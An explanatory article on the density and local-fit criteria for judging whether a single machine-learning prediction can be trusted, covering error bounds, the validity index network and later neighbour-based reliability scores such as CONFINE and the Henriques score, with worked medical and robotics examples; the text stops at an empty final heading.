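# The density and local-fit criteria for trusting a model's prediction on a new input

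## What do the two criteria say, and why should they make a prediction trustworthy?

The density and local-fit criteria are tests of whether a single prediction from a machine-learning model is reliable. The model learns from training examples, each of which pairs an input (such as a patient's test results) with a recorded answer (whether the patient had a tumour), and then predicts the answers for inputs where they are unknown. Under the density criterion, a prediction is reliable only if the training data contain examples similar to the new input. The local-fit criterion requires the model's errors on those similar examples to be small. Both criteria concern pointwise reliability, which is how far a user can trust one particular prediction, as opposed to how accurate the model is on average. Researchers built them into neural networks in the early 1990s, and later work on medical prediction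 has adopted them.

*Evaluating pointwise reliability of machine learning prediction* (Nicora, Rios and colleagues, 2022) describes a classifier that uses laboratory tests and MRI images to estimate the probability that a patient has a tumour. For one patient it returns 0.89, which is above the cut-off of 0.5, so it labels the patient positive. The doctor knows this probability and the classifier's overall accuracy, but they aren't enough to determine how much to trust the label.

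Developers measure accuracy on held-out data, which are labelled examples kept out of training, so the figure is fair for the tested population as a whole. But because it is an average, it can hide poor performance on a small group. Suppose the classifier is right on 950 of 1,000 held-out patients, with 30 of its 50 mistakes among 960 ordinary patients and the other 20 among 40 patients with a rare condition. Its overall accuracy is 95%, but it is right only half the time for patients with the rare condition. Saria and Subbaswamy (2019), in *Tutorial*, an overview of safe and reliable machine learning, warn of this problem when a group is scarce in the data. They also describe a model that diagnosed pneumonia from chest X-rays. Its held-out accuracy was high, and correct for patients at the hospital where its developers had trained it, but the model did significantly worse at two other hospital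 networks.

The 0.89 is at least specific to this patient, but it comes from the same fitted function whose soundness is in question. Schulam and Saria (2019), in *Can You Trust This Prediction?*, cite earlier findings that large neural networks give poorly calibrated probabilities. Among all the cases a network assigns 0.89, the share that turn out positive may be far from 89%. Developers can correct for this, but calibration again describes a whole group of cases, so a model can be right about its 0.89s on average and still be badly wrong about some recognisable subset of them. Nicora and colleagues add that calibration deteriorates when the incoming data drift away from the training data, which is when a doctor would most want a warning.

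The doctor lacks evidence from outside the model's output, namely whether the training data included patients like this one and how well the model did on them.

### The definitions, and the two failures behind them

Answering those questions requires a similarity measure and the model's residuals. A similarity measure is a rule for how alike two inputs are. The simplest is a distance between their features, such as age and blood values. The training examples most similar to the new input under the chosen measure are its neighbours. A residual is the difference between the model's output and the recorded answer on one example.

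The density criterion requires the new input to have close neighbours. It concerns only inputs, so it can be checked without looking at any answers. The local-fit criterion also depends on the model, because it requires the residuals on those neighbours to be small. Schulam and Saria phrase each criterion with "if" (a prediction is reliable if similar examples exist, and if the model has small error on them). "Only if" is safer, since neither condition is enough without the other.

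The density criterion is meant to catch inputs that have no close neighbours in the training data. If the tumour classifier learned only from adults and the new patient is a child, it will still return a probability, and nothing in the number will look odd. Kramer, Leonard and Ungar, in *Method and apparatus for pattern mapping system with self-reliability check*, a patent for a neural network that reports on its own reliability, criticise the networks of their day for not flagging when they were extrapolating, so that a user could rely on an invalid output without noticing. Checking that each feature lies within the range seen in training does not help much. A training set may include six-year-olds and people who weigh 90 kg, but no six-year-old who weighs 90 kg. When features vary together, as Kramer and colleagues observe, the box formed by their separate ranges has large empty regions,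 and range checks pass inputs that fall in them.

The local-fit criterion can catch poor predictions that the density criterion misses. Suppose the training data include many patients with scar tissue from earlier surgery, and the model tends to mistake scars for tumours. A new patient with a scar has many close neighbours, so the density criterion is satisfied, but the prediction is still poor. According to the patent, a model's accuracy can vary between regions because training examples are spread unevenly and because the recorded answers are noisier in some regions than in others. Training usually minimises the total error over all the examples, and a poor fit in a small region barely changes that total.

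According to Nicora and colleagues, the density criterion is there because new cases may have changed since training, and the local-fit criterion is there because the model was never perfectly accurate, at least on some subsets of its training data.

A flexible model can memorise its training examples. Its residuals on them are then close to zero everywhere, whether or not it has learned anything useful about the inputs in between. Measuring residuals on held-out neighbours avoids this problem.

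### The error bound

So far the argument for the criteria has been common sense. A short derivation also shows why they should work and what they depend on.

Let f be the model and g the true function, which gives the right answer for every input. Let x be the new input and x' a training example at distance d from it. Assume that f changes by at most L_f per unit of distance, and g by at most L_g. These bounds are called Lipschitz constants.

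The quantity of interest is the gap between f(x) and g(x), the model's error on the new input. Nobody can measure it directly, because g(x) is the unknown answer. But one can get from f(x) to g(x) by a detour through the training example:

- from f(x) to f(x'), the model's output changes by at most L_f × d;
- from f(x') to g(x'), the gap is the model's error at the training example;
- from g(x') to g(x), the true answer changes by at most L_g × d.

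The direct gap cannot exceed the sum of the three steps (this is the triangle inequality), so

|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ |f(x') − g(x')| + (L_f + L_g) × d

The first term on the right is local fit. The second is density, in the sense that it shrinks as the nearest example gets closer. Take L_f = 2 and L_g = 3, so that each unit of distance can add up to 5 to the error:

| Training example | Its error | Its distance | Largest possible error at x |
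|---|---|---|---|
| Close and well fitted | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 + 5 × 0.05 = 0.35 |
| Well fitted but far away | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 + 5 × 1 = 5.1 |
| Close but badly fitted | 2 | 0.05 | 2 + 5 × 0.05 = 2.25 |

Only the close, well-fitted example gives a useful guarantee. The other two rows show the two failures described above. In both, reducing the term that is already small barely lowers the bound. For example, if the error at the neighbour is 2, the bound is still 2 even when the distance is zero.

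The 5.1 is an upper limit on the error, not an estimate of it. The model may be exactly right at that input, but the known examples give no assurance that it is. A user who rejects every prediction with a high bound will therefore reject some good ones.

The sum L_f + L_g is also a worst-case figure, since it allows for the model and the truth moving in opposite directions. The bound needs only a constant that limits how fast the error itself can change. If f rises by 2 per unit and g rises by 3 in the same direction, the gap between them grows by only 1 per unit, and the bound for the distant example falls from 5.1 to 1.1. *Planning with Learned Dynamics* (Knuth, Chou and colleagues, 2020) uses this smaller constant. In its illustration, a straight line approximates a curve on the interval from −1 to 2. No point of the interval is further than 0.3633 from a training example, the largest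 training error is 0.1161, and the error changes by at most 0.1919 per unit. Multiplying the distance by the constant and adding the training error puts the model within about 0.186 of the truth everywhere on the interval. The guarantee does not extend outside the interval, where the constant may be larger.

They wanted to decide where a robot can rely on a learned model of its own motion, and their procedure applies both criteria almost literally. They discard the training points where the model's error is unusually high, draw a ball of fixed radius around each remaining point, and let the robot plan only inside the balls. They tested this on models of a quadrotor and a robot arm. A comparison planner used the same learned models but ignored the error bound and did not check that a controller could keep the robot to its plan. With that planner, the robot could drift off course and become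 unsafe.

The inequality holds for every example x', not just the nearest, so the best guarantee is the lowest bound that any example gives. *Model Error Propagation via Learned Contraction Metrics for Safe Feedback Motion Planning* (2021) and *Fighting Uncertainty with Gradients* (2023) both include this refinement. The badly fitted neighbour gave a bound of 2.25. If another example lies on the other side of x at a distance of 0.34, and the model's error at that example is 0.1, the bound is 0.1 + 5 × 0.34 = 1.8, which is lower even though the example is farther away. A single bad neighbour is therefore a reason to doubt the prediction, but not enough by itself to reject it.

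Despite its name, the density criterion has become a statement about distance. One close example is enough for the bound, and a hundred more at the same spot would not lower it. *Fighting Uncertainty with Gradients* connects density and distance by replacing the distance to the nearest example with a smoothed distance computed from all of them. Each training example contributes a weight that falls off with its distance from x along a bell curve, and the smoothed distance shrinks as the sum of the weights grows. That sum is, up to a constant factor, a standard estimate of how densely the data lie around x. The smoothed distance provides a workable formula, but its bound is somewhat looser than the one from the plain distance. The main reason to want many neighbours is that the data can be noisy.

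### Why one neighbour is not enough

The bound uses the model's error at x', which is the distance between its prediction and the true value there. But we can observe only the residual, the distance between the prediction and the recorded answer. The residual includes any noise in the recorded answer, and we can't tell from a single example how much of it is noise and how much is error.

In the tumour example, the true function is the probability that a patient with given test results has a tumour, but each patient's record contains only a yes or a no. Suppose the model's output of 0.89 is exactly right. A neighbour with a tumour then produces a residual of 0.11 in size, and a neighbour without one produces a residual of 0.89. Even a perfect model will produce the larger residual 11 times in 100, so the doctor can learn almost nothing about the model's fit from one neighbour. If the doctor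 instead checks 100 similar held-out patients, all with outputs near 0.89, and the model fits well in this region, about 89 of them should have tumours, give or take three or so by chance. A count of 60 would be strong evidence of a poor fit. With only ten neighbours, the chance variation is about ten percentage points, so the doctor could detect only a gross misfit.

Each additional neighbour tends to lie further from x. With the constants used above, an example at distance 0.2 can already differ from x by a full unit of error. Noise swamps an estimate from too few neighbours, but adding more eventually makes the estimate describe patients who are no longer much like the one in question. The bound does not determine how many neighbours to use.

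Climaco and Garcke (2023), in *On minimizing the training set fill distance in machine learning regression*, extend the bound to noisy answers. They consider a pool of inputs of which only some have labels, and they define the fill distance h as the largest distance from any input in the pool to its nearest labelled example. When one measures error as the absolute difference between output and answer, the expected error on any unlabelled input is at most

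h × (L_f + L_g) + ε + ε_L

where ε_L is the model's largest expected error on the labelled examples and ε limits how far, on average, an answer strays from its expected value at a given input. The first and last terms are density and local fit again. The middle one is new, and neither more data nor a better model removes it, since it reflects scatter in the answers themselves. Where that scatter is large, the local-fit criterion will flag predictions as unreliable even if the model has learned the true function perfectly. That seems the right outcome for a user who cares how far the eventual answer will be from the prediction. For someone who is checking the model for mistakes it is a false alarm.

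Climaco and Garcke also computed their bound in a case where they knew the true function. They took 1,000 points in a square, set the answer at each point to the product of its two coordinates, and fitted a linear model to 10, 30 or 50 of them. The bound followed the general behaviour of the model's largest actual error, with and without noise, but it was not tight. When they chose well-spread training points, the largest error quickly levelled off, and the bound did not reproduce this. They also report that spreading out the training points lowers the largest error much more reliably than the average error, which random selection can lower about as much. This fits the argument, which limits how bad a prediction can be but does not estimate how bad it will typically be.

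### What the bound takes for granted

The derivation is airtight given its assumptions, so any doubt about the criteria has to be a doubt about those.

The bound requires a true function that changes smoothly and a value for L_g, the limit on how fast that function can change. Developers can control the model's own constant. For example, *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks* (Ataei, Dhiman and Khojasteh, 2025) rescales a network's weights during training so that its output cannot change faster than a chosen rate. Developers cannot set L_g this way, because it depends on the world rather than the model. The paper gives a simple version of the bound, twice a shared constant times the distance to the nearest example, plus a limit on the noise, and describes it as a guarantee only where the constant is known. If the true function jumps, as when a drug is harmless up to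 some dose and toxic just above it, no finite constant exists, and two nearly identical inputs can have entirely different answers.

Knuth and colleagues estimate the constant from data. They draw many pairs of points, record the steepest change in error, and use the statistics of extreme values to extrapolate to a ceiling that should hold with a chosen probability. That probability is exact only in the limit of infinitely many samples. Noise also undermines the method, because two samples with the same input but different recorded answers imply an infinite slope. For most applications of the criteria, nobody has a credible value for L_g. The bound then explains why closeness and small residuals ought to help, but the actual error limit remains unknown.

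The distance must also reflect the differences that affect the outcome. The inequality holds for any distance, but a poorly chosen one makes the constants so large that the guarantee is useless. If age is measured in days and blood pressure in the usual units, two patients born a year apart are 365 units apart on age alone, and a dangerous difference in blood pressure barely changes the distance. Schulam and Saria also object to straight-line distance between features because a neural network computes its own internal description of each input, and two inputs that are far apart in the raw data may be nearly the same in that description. Their algorithm therefore takes its similarity measure from the model. A worse problem arises when the deciding fact is missing from the data. If nobody recorded which patients take a blood thinner, two patients can be at distance zero and have different outcomes,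 and no similarity measure built on the recorded features will separate them.

Finally, the relation between input and answer must not have changed since training. The third step of the detour compares g at x' with g at x, which assumes that the same g produced the old answers and will produce the new one. This assumption fails under concept shift, a change in how the correct answer depends on the input. If the true answer at x has moved by s since training, the bound grows by s, and the shift can't be detected from the inputs or the old residuals. Saria and Subbaswamy note that a prediction tool can itself cause concept shift when doctors change their practice in response to its advice.

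### Where the names come from

The current names come mainly from two 2019 publications, both co-written by Saria. Saria and Subbaswamy borrow from reliability engineering to divide the work into preventing failures, identifying them when they occur, and maintaining the system afterwards. They list the "density principle" and the "local fit principle" under identifying failures, as ways to monitor a deployed model by checking its output for each new input and rejecting it if it looks unreliable. Schulam and Saria call the same two tests criteria. Nicora and colleagues returned to "principles" in 2022 without changing the meaning.

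Neither 2019 publication claims the ideas as new. Schulam and Saria credit them to a 1992 article by Leonard, Kramer and Ungar, which presented a neural network that computes its own reliability. The same three are the inventors on the patent, which continues a September 1991 application. The patent uses "extrapolation" for an input in a region with little or no training data, and "local goodness of fit" for the network's accuracy around a given input. According to the patent, nobody had yet defined a measure of either for neural networks.

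## How did the first network report both criteria with its output?

Leonard, Kramer and Ungar's validity index network returns measures of reliability with each prediction. If it predicts M quantities, it has M + 1 further outputs: a confidence limit for each quantity and one measure of how much training data lies near the input. One density measure is enough because density depends only on the inputs. The network measures fit separately for each quantity because a model may predict one well and another badly. The patent by Kramer and colleagues gives the full design.

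Both measures depend on what counts as near, and Kramer and colleagues call the size of the neighbourhood crucial. Having too few or too many neighbours affects both the error estimate and the density test, which becomes oversensitive when neighbourhoods are very small and insensitive when they are very large. If a single neighbourhood covers all the data, the local error equals the overall error and the density test detects nothing. The inventors took their neighbourhoods from the model itself, choosing a type of network that already divides the data into local regions to make its predictions.

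### Why the older tests for extrapolation fell short

Statisticians already had ways to check whether an input lies outside the data. The simplest checks each feature separately against its range, so it passes the six-year-old who weighs 90 kg. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input is from the centre of the training data, scaled by the spread of the data in that direction. It allows for features that vary together, so it would probably flag that child. But it is strictly appropriate only when the data form a single bell-shaped cloud, and Kramer and colleagues consider it particularly poor for data that are skewed or have several clusters. Suppose a classifier's training patients came from a children's hospital and a geriatric ward, and their average age is 40. A 40-year-old patient is then close to the centre of the data, although no training patient is near that age.

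The convex hull fails on the same patient. It is the smallest convex shape that contains all the training points (in two dimensions, the shape of a rubber band stretched around them), so it includes any gap between clusters and the hollow of a crescent. The network's inventors wanted a measure that assumes nothing about the overall shape of the data.

### Radial basis functions

A radial basis function network has one layer of hidden units between its inputs and its outputs. Each unit h has a centre x_h, which is a point in the space of inputs, and a width σ_h. Its response to an input x, called its activation, is

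a_h(x) = exp(−‖x − x_h‖² / σ_h²)

where ‖x − x_h‖ is the straight-line distance from the input to the centre. The activation is 1 at the centre, 0.37 at a distance of one width and 0.02 at two widths. Each output of the network is a constant plus a weighted sum of the activations.

A radial unit is active only in a closed region around its centre, so its activation also indicates whether the input is near the examples that the unit represents. In the more common networks trained by backpropagation, a hidden unit is active on one side of a flat boundary, however far the input is from that boundary.

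Training has three stages and follows a 1989 method by Moody and Darken. First, a clustering algorithm groups the training inputs and places a unit at the centre of each group. The width of each unit is then the root-mean-square distance from its centre to the P nearest other centres, where P is a setting that controls how much the units overlap. Finally, least squares finds the output weights that best reproduce the recorded answers.

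### The density measure

The patent starts with a simple measure, the maximum activation over all the units. A value below 0.5 means that the input is more than 0.83 widths from every centre, which the network treats as extrapolation. This measure shows whether there is training data nearby but not how much, because a unit that represents three examples gives the same reading as one that represents 300.

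The second measure estimates the density itself. It first computes an effective number of training examples for each unit by adding up the unit's activations over all K of them:

n_h = Σ_k a_h(x_k)

An example at the unit's centre counts in full, and one that is a width away counts as 0.37 of an example. The unit's volume is the integral of its activation over the input space, which for N features is

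V_h = (√π × σ_h)^N

and its density is its share of the examples divided by its volume:

ρ_h = (n_h / K) / V_h

To get the density at a new input, the network averages the unit densities, weighted by how strongly the input activates each unit:

ρ(x) = Σ_h a_h(x) ρ_h / (Σ_h a_h(x) + 1 − max_h a_h(x))

The last term in the denominator, 1 minus the maximum activation, represents the space outside all the units and acts as one more unit with a density of zero. It is close to zero near a centre, but far from every centre it approaches 1 while the numerator approaches zero, so the estimated density also approaches zero. Without this term, the estimate would be an ordinary weighted average, which would approach the density of the nearest unit, and an input far from all the data could appear to lie in a crowded region.

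The raw densities are hard to interpret because they depend strongly on the number of features. With 13 features, a unit twice as wide has 8,192 times the volume. Kramer and colleagues therefore divide each density by the highest one they find at the unit centres and the points between pairs of centres. This puts the densities on a scale from 0 to 1.

### The confidence limit

For local fit, the network stores the typical size of the errors around each unit. Their variance, s_h², comes from the squared errors on all the training examples, each weighted by its activation at that unit. The unit's 95% confidence limit is then

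CL_h = t × s_h / √n_h

where t is the critical value of Student's t distribution with n_h − 1 degrees of freedom. This multiplier is about 2 when the unit has plenty of examples and rises when it has few (2.8 for five), since a variance estimated from a handful of errors is itself uncertain. The limit at a new input is again a weighted average:

CL(x) = Σ_h a_h(x) CL_h / Σ_h a_h(x)

This limit applies to the average error near a unit, so it narrows as examples accumulate. A user who wants to know how far a single recorded answer may fall from the prediction needs a wider one, for which the patent gives

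CL'_h = t × s_h × √(1 + 1/n_h)

With 40 effective examples, the first limit is 0.32 × s_h and the second is 2.05 × s_h. The confidence bands in the patent's examples use the second.

The wider limit is also the safer measure of local fit. Both formulas assume that the errors around a unit average out to zero. Suppose the model is too high by 1 at all 100 examples near some unit. Then s_h is about 1, and the narrower limit is about 0.2, a fifth of the real error, and more examples would shrink it further. The wider limit is about 2, which covers the error. Kramer and colleagues concede that their assumptions would hold exactly only if the network had the same form as the true function, and they claim only an indication of relative accuracy in the cases they studied.

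### Why the errors must come from held-out data

The errors used to calculate s_h come from cross-validation, not from the finished network's residuals on its own training data. Cross-validation splits the data into equal parts, trains a network on all but one part, measures its errors on the part left out, and repeats this for each part. The inventors prefer ten parts for sets of 100 examples or more, and for smaller sets they leave out one example at a time. Each example's error therefore comes from a network trained without that example, and the final network can still use all the data.

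Training residuals would make the confidence limits too narrow, most of all where data are scarce. Once the centres and widths are fixed, finding the output weights is a linear regression, and for linear regression there is an exact relation:

error with the example left out = training residual / (1 − leverage)

The leverage of an example lies between 0 and 1 and measures how strongly its recorded answer pulls the fitted output towards that answer. In a crowded region it may be 0.05, and the training residual is then nearly equal to the error that the network would have made without the example. An isolated example with a unit almost to itself may have a leverage of 0.95, which makes its training residual only a twentieth of that error. The small residual would make the prediction there look like one of the best in the data, even though it rests on a single recorded answer.

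The leverages of all the examples add up to the number of fitted weights. In the inventors' test on a chemical reactor, the network had 75 units and a constant, so it fitted 76 weights per output to 114 examples. The average leverage was therefore about two thirds, and an example with that leverage has a left-out error three times its training residual.

Cross-validated errors have two weaknesses. First, they come from sister networks, not the one in use, although with ten or more parts each sister is trained on at least 90% of the data and should perform similarly. Second, the stored errors are probably a little too small, because Kramer and colleagues compared many network structures (about 25 for the reactor) and kept the one with the lowest cross-validated error, which favours structures that did well partly by luck. They call the error estimate unbiased, but that is true of a structure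 fixed in advance, not one chosen this way.

### The tests on a curve and a reactor

The first test used a curve with a single input, y = 0.5 sin(1.5πx + π/2) + 2. The 50 training examples had inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the noise in their answers had a standard deviation of 0.03. Cross-validation selected a network with eight units. With a threshold of 0.5, the maximum activation flagged inputs below −1.27 and above 1.09 as extrapolation. For the density measure, the inventors set the threshold at 0.554, the lowest density at any training example, and it flagged inputs below −1.1 and above 0.99.

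The density boundaries are closer to the true ones. Between −1 and −1.27, the true function climbs from 2.0 to about 2.48, nearly half of its full range. The network had no training examples there, yet the maximum-activation test would have accepted its predictions throughout that interval. However, when the threshold is set at the training minimum, one stray training example in an otherwise empty region can lower the threshold for every later input.

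Two variations showed that the measures respond to different properties of the data. When the noise grew from left to right, the confidence band widened with it, but the density measures stayed much the same because they use only the inputs. In the other variation, the noise was constant, but training examples were 19 times as dense at the right end as at the left. The band was wider on the left, where the network had less data. The density measure also reflected the imbalance, but the maximum activation did not.

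The reactor test was closer to a real application. In a simulated tank, chemical A turns into product R and gives off heat, and R can turn back into A. The network had to predict the concentration of R and the temperature in the tank from the current feed temperature and the last six readings of feed temperature and concentration. It learned from an hour of simulated operation in which the feed temperature varied at random between 370 and 430 K. Extrapolation would be dangerous because, once the tank is hotter than 434 K, a warmer feed lowers the concentration of R instead of raising it. A controller that relied on the relation from lower temperatures would then correct in the wrong direction.

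The inventors simulated 15 minutes of normal operation and then raised the target feed temperature by 1.5 K per minute. After minute 22 the network no longer predicted either quantity accurately, and the density measure fell below 0.33, its lowest value on the training data. The maximum activation stayed around 0.5 and dropped clearly below that only after minute 30, when the target temperature had risen another 12 K. The density measure reacted sooner because the process entered a region of sparse data before it left the units' regions. This was a single simulated run with a steady drift, so it shows that the alarm can coincide with the failure but gives little evidence of how often the alarm would reject good predictions.

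### Classifiers get only the density measure

The inventors drop the local-fit measure for classifiers and keep the two measures of extrapolation, because a yes-or-no answer leaves a residual even when the predicted probability is exactly right. A tumour classifier built to this design would therefore have no confidence limits.

Even these depend on the number of units in the network, which can't be chosen by accuracy alone. In a fault-diagnosis example with two measurements, networks with nine to 30 units had about the same error rate, but the extrapolation boundary followed the training data only coarsely with 15 units and much better with 30. Selecting a classifier only for its accuracy may therefore result in a poor density measure.

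Another method from the same year also judged reliability without looking at errors on similar examples. Pomerleau (1992), in *Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation*, measured how accurately an autonomous driving network could reconstruct its input from its internal representation, and treated a good reconstruction as a sign of a reliable output. He reports that this estimated reliability well for driving. But a network can encode a familiar scene well and still steer badly in it, and the local-fit criterion is meant to catch this kind of failure.

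### The confidence limit far from the data

The confidence limit has no counterpart to the term for outside space, and this makes it misleading on distant inputs. Take a network with one input and two units, both of width 1. The first has its centre at 0, with 40 effective examples out of 100 and a confidence limit of 0.1. The second has its centre at 2, with 10 effective examples and a limit of 0.4. The formulas give:

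| Input | Density | Confidence limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (midway between the units) | 0.076 | 0.250 |
| 0 (centre of the first unit) | 0.223 | 0.105 |
| −1 | 0.083 | 0.100 |
| −2 | 0.004 | 0.100 |
| −3 | 0.00003 | 0.100 |

As the input moves left from 0, the density falls almost to nothing, but the confidence limit settles at 0.1, the first unit's value. The limit is slightly narrower at −3 than at the centre of the data because the second unit, which fits worse, has lost the little influence it had there. The prediction at −3 is worthless because all the activations are close to zero, so the network returns little more than its constant term, whatever the true answer is.

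The confidence limit for an input is a weighted average of the limits that the network stored for its units, so it cannot be wider than the widest of them, however unusual the input is. The density formula avoids this problem by assigning the outside space a density of zero. Nobody can assign that space an error in the same way, because it contains no examples from which to compute one.

Kramer and colleagues therefore check for extrapolation first, and treat the output as unreliable if they find it. The confidence limit matters only for inputs that pass this check. Scores that average the residuals of an input's nearest neighbours need the same check, because every input has nearest neighbours, even if they are far away.

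## How are the criteria computed for a model that is already trained?

The validity index network takes its neighbourhoods from its own hidden units, so it doesn't work for a logistic regression or random forest that is already trained. Later methods work with any model because they compute both criteria using only the training examples, the model's outputs and a distance between inputs.

The recipe has four steps:

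- scale the features, so that the choice of units does not decide the distance;
- choose a distance, usually the straight-line one;
- choose a radius and take every training example within it as a neighbour, or choose a number k and take the k nearest examples;
- measure how crowded the neighbourhood is and how well the model does in it.

With a fixed radius, the number of neighbours measures density. With the k nearest neighbours, that number is always k, so the distance to the k-th neighbour measures density instead. An input may have no neighbours within a fixed radius, in which case local fit can't be computed, but the input has already failed the density criterion.

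### Scaling the features and choosing the radius

Correia, Paredes and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Methods for Pointwise Reliability*, applied this method to records from a private hospital in Indonesia. Their model uses age, sex and six blood measurements to predict whether a patient needs inpatient or outpatient care. They scaled each numerical feature so that its lowest recorded value became 0 and its highest became 1.

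This common choice of scaling gives the features unequal weight in the distance. The highest white-cell count is 76.6, while the average is 8.7, so most patients fall within a small part of the scale. After scaling, the standard deviation is 0.06 for the white-cell count and 0.22 for age. A typical difference in age therefore adds more than three times as much distance as a typical difference in white-cell count. Sex is coded as 0 or 1, which puts any man and any woman at least 1 apart. With the radius of 0.107 that Correia and colleagues used, neighbours are always of the same sex and within about ten years of age. Nobody decided that these limits suit the medical question. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation would have given age and white-cell count equal weight, but the method includes no check of whether that would be better.

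Correia and colleagues set the radius with a method from Henriques and colleagues, who had published a reliability score for cardiovascular risk models in 2024. One computes the distances between all pairs of training examples and takes a low percentile of them as the radius. The average number of training examples within that radius then becomes the number of neighbours that a new input should have. The Indonesian records gave these options:

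| Percentile of pairwise distances | Radius | Neighbours wanted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.087 | 3 |
| 0.25 | 0.107 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 0.124 | 19 |
| 0.75 | 0.136 | 29 |
| 5 | 0.223 | 198 |

One choice sets both the radius and the number of neighbours. If a share p of all pairs lies within the radius, each of the n training examples has p × (n − 1) neighbours on average. For 3,970 records and a share of 0.25%, that is 9.9, which appears in the table as 9. A percentile that suits one data set can therefore be useless for another of a different size. Henriques and colleagues used the fifth percentile and required 11 neighbours, but here the fifth percentile would have meant requiring 198.

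Correia and colleagues picked 0.25 as a reasonable balance between a strict radius and a workable number of neighbours. They did not test whether another radius would have given a better score. Briesemeister, Rahnenführer and Kohlbacher (2012), in *No Longer Confidential*, used the training set to choose k, the number of neighbours. They repeatedly split the set in half, computed their scores with different values of k, and averaged the values that worked best. This takes more computation, but it tunes k for predicting errors.

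### Errors, labels and outputs

Once the neighbours are known, three things can be measured on them, and the literature often calls all three local fit. In the strict sense, which Nicora and colleagues use, local fit depends on the model's residuals on the neighbours. Some methods measure only whether the neighbours' recorded answers (their labels, in classification) agree with each other, without using the model's predictions for them. Others measure whether the model gives similar outputs for the neighbours, but don't compare those outputs with the recorded answers.

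The three can come apart completely. Suppose a classifier has just made a prediction for an input with ten neighbours:

| Situation around the input | Labels that match the new prediction | Model outputs that match it | Neighbours the model gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well inside a class, good fit | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| On a class boundary, perfect fit | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Noisy labels | 6 | 10 | 6 |
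| Model wrong throughout the region | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Stable outputs are the weakest evidence of the three, because a model can be consistently wrong. For example, a tumour classifier that mistakes every scar for a tumour gives stable outputs among patients with scars. Disagreement among nearby labels is a useful warning when the labels are noisy, but nearby labels also disagree at a class boundary, even if the model makes no mistakes there.

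### CONFINE and CONFIVE

Briesemeister and colleagues built one score from errors and another from recorded answers, which makes it possible to compare the two. Both are for regression, where the model predicts a number. CONFINE uses the model's mean squared error on the k nearest neighbours, and CONFIVE uses the variance of the neighbours' recorded answers. Correia (2025), in *Estimating Pointwise Reliability of Machine Learning Predictions in Clinical Context*, writes them as

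CONFINE(x) = 1 − (1/k) Σ (y_i − f(x_i))²

CONFIVE(x) = 1 − (1/(k − 1)) Σ (y_i − ȳ)²

where y_i is the recorded answer for neighbour x_i, f(x_i) is the model's output for it, and ȳ is the average of the k answers. Suppose three neighbours have the answers 10, 12 and 14, and the model predicts all three exactly. CONFINE is 1, its highest possible value, while CONFIVE is 1 − 4 = −3. If the model instead returns 12 for all three, CONFINE falls to −1.67 and CONFIVE stays at −3, because the model plays no part in it.

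A raw score of −3 means little to a user, so Briesemeister and colleagues replace it with the share of training predictions that have a lower score, which always lies between 0 and 1. They then collect the errors of the training predictions with similar converted scores, discard the most extreme errors at both ends, and use the remaining range as an interval around the new prediction. Building the interval directly from the errors of the k neighbours worked less well, perhaps because k errors are too few to locate the ends of a range.

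To test the scores, they checked whether wide intervals went with large errors. Their measure is the correlation between the two, divided by the highest correlation that the same widths and errors could have in any order. It is 1 for a perfect ordering and around 0 for a useless one. They used synthetic data, 12 data sets on how strongly peptides (short protein fragments) bind to molecules of the immune system, and eight on the biological activity of small chemical compounds. With linear regression as the model, the averages were:

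| Method | What it measures | Synthetic, over 100 examples | Peptides | Compounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONFINE | Errors on neighbours | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| CONFIVE | Variance of neighbours' answers | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Number of neighbours | Density | 0.12 | 0.10 | −0.03 |
| Average distance to the training data | Density | 0.12 | 0.11 | −0.02 |
| Bagging | Disagreement among models trained on resampled data | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.20 |

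The correlations are modest but can still be useful. On the peptide data, the predictions with the narrowest CONFINE intervals had a mean squared error 39% lower than predictions overall. The reductions for the two density measures were 17% and 18%.

CONFIVE did almost as well as CONFINE on the peptides but poorly on the synthetic data. This is probably because the synthetic noise is equally strong everywhere, so a linear model's errors depend mainly on how far the true curve bends away from the model's line. Neighbours' answers vary most where the curve is steep, but a model can follow a steep slope without error.

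Both scores did worse on the compound data sets, which are small and have many features, so an input's nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it. On synthetic sets of 100 examples or fewer, CONFINE's correlation was also only 0.05, and bagging again did better. With a more flexible model, support vector regression, the correlation on the compounds was 0.23 for CONFINE and 0.15 for bagging. CONFINE took 9 milliseconds per prediction, while bagging took about three seconds.

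Briesemeister and colleagues used cross-validation, so every test example came from the same data set as the training data, and few can have been far from all the training examples. The density measures therefore had little opportunity to help. The results support measuring errors on neighbours when inputs are of a familiar kind, but don't show that density is unnecessary for unfamiliar inputs.

### The product of density and agreement

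The score of Henriques and colleagues combines density with two kinds of agreement. It is for classifiers and uses a fixed radius. If n training examples lie within the radius and m are wanted,

score = min(n/m, 1) × (labels that match the prediction / n) × (model outputs that match the prediction / n)

Suppose a new patient has 6 neighbours where 9 are wanted. Five of the six have the label that the model predicts for the new patient, and the model predicts that same label for all six. The density is 6/9 = 0.67, the label agreement is 5/6 = 0.83, and the output agreement is 1, so the score is 0.67 × 0.83 × 1 = 0.56. With so few neighbours, one label changes the score a lot. The score would be 0.44 if four of the six labels matched the prediction, and 0.67 if all six did.

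In this example, the label agreement is also the model's accuracy on the neighbours. The model predicts the same label for every neighbour as for the new patient, so it is right about the neighbours whose true label matches that prediction. The score is density times local fit.

The equivalence no longer holds when the model's outputs differ among the neighbours. Suppose the new input lies on a class boundary, where half the neighbours have the predicted label, and the model classifies every neighbour correctly. Half the neighbours' labels and half the model's outputs for them match the new prediction, so at full density the score is 1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the model instead reverses the two classes and misclassifies every neighbour, half the labels and half the outputs still match, and the score is again 0.25.

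With two classes, if a is the label agreement and b is the output agreement, the model's accuracy on the neighbours can be anywhere from |a + b − 1| to 1 − |a − b|. In the worked example, both limits are 0.83. When a and b are both one half, the limits are 0 and 1, so the agreements give no information about local fit.

A low score near a boundary can still be justified, because a small error in a blood test could put a patient on the wrong side of it, however accurate the model is on the neighbours. But someone who reads 0.25 as a sign of a poor model may try to fix a model that works well. Reporting accuracy on the neighbours beside the label agreement would distinguish a poor model from an input near a boundary, without extra data.

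### Strong and weak distrust

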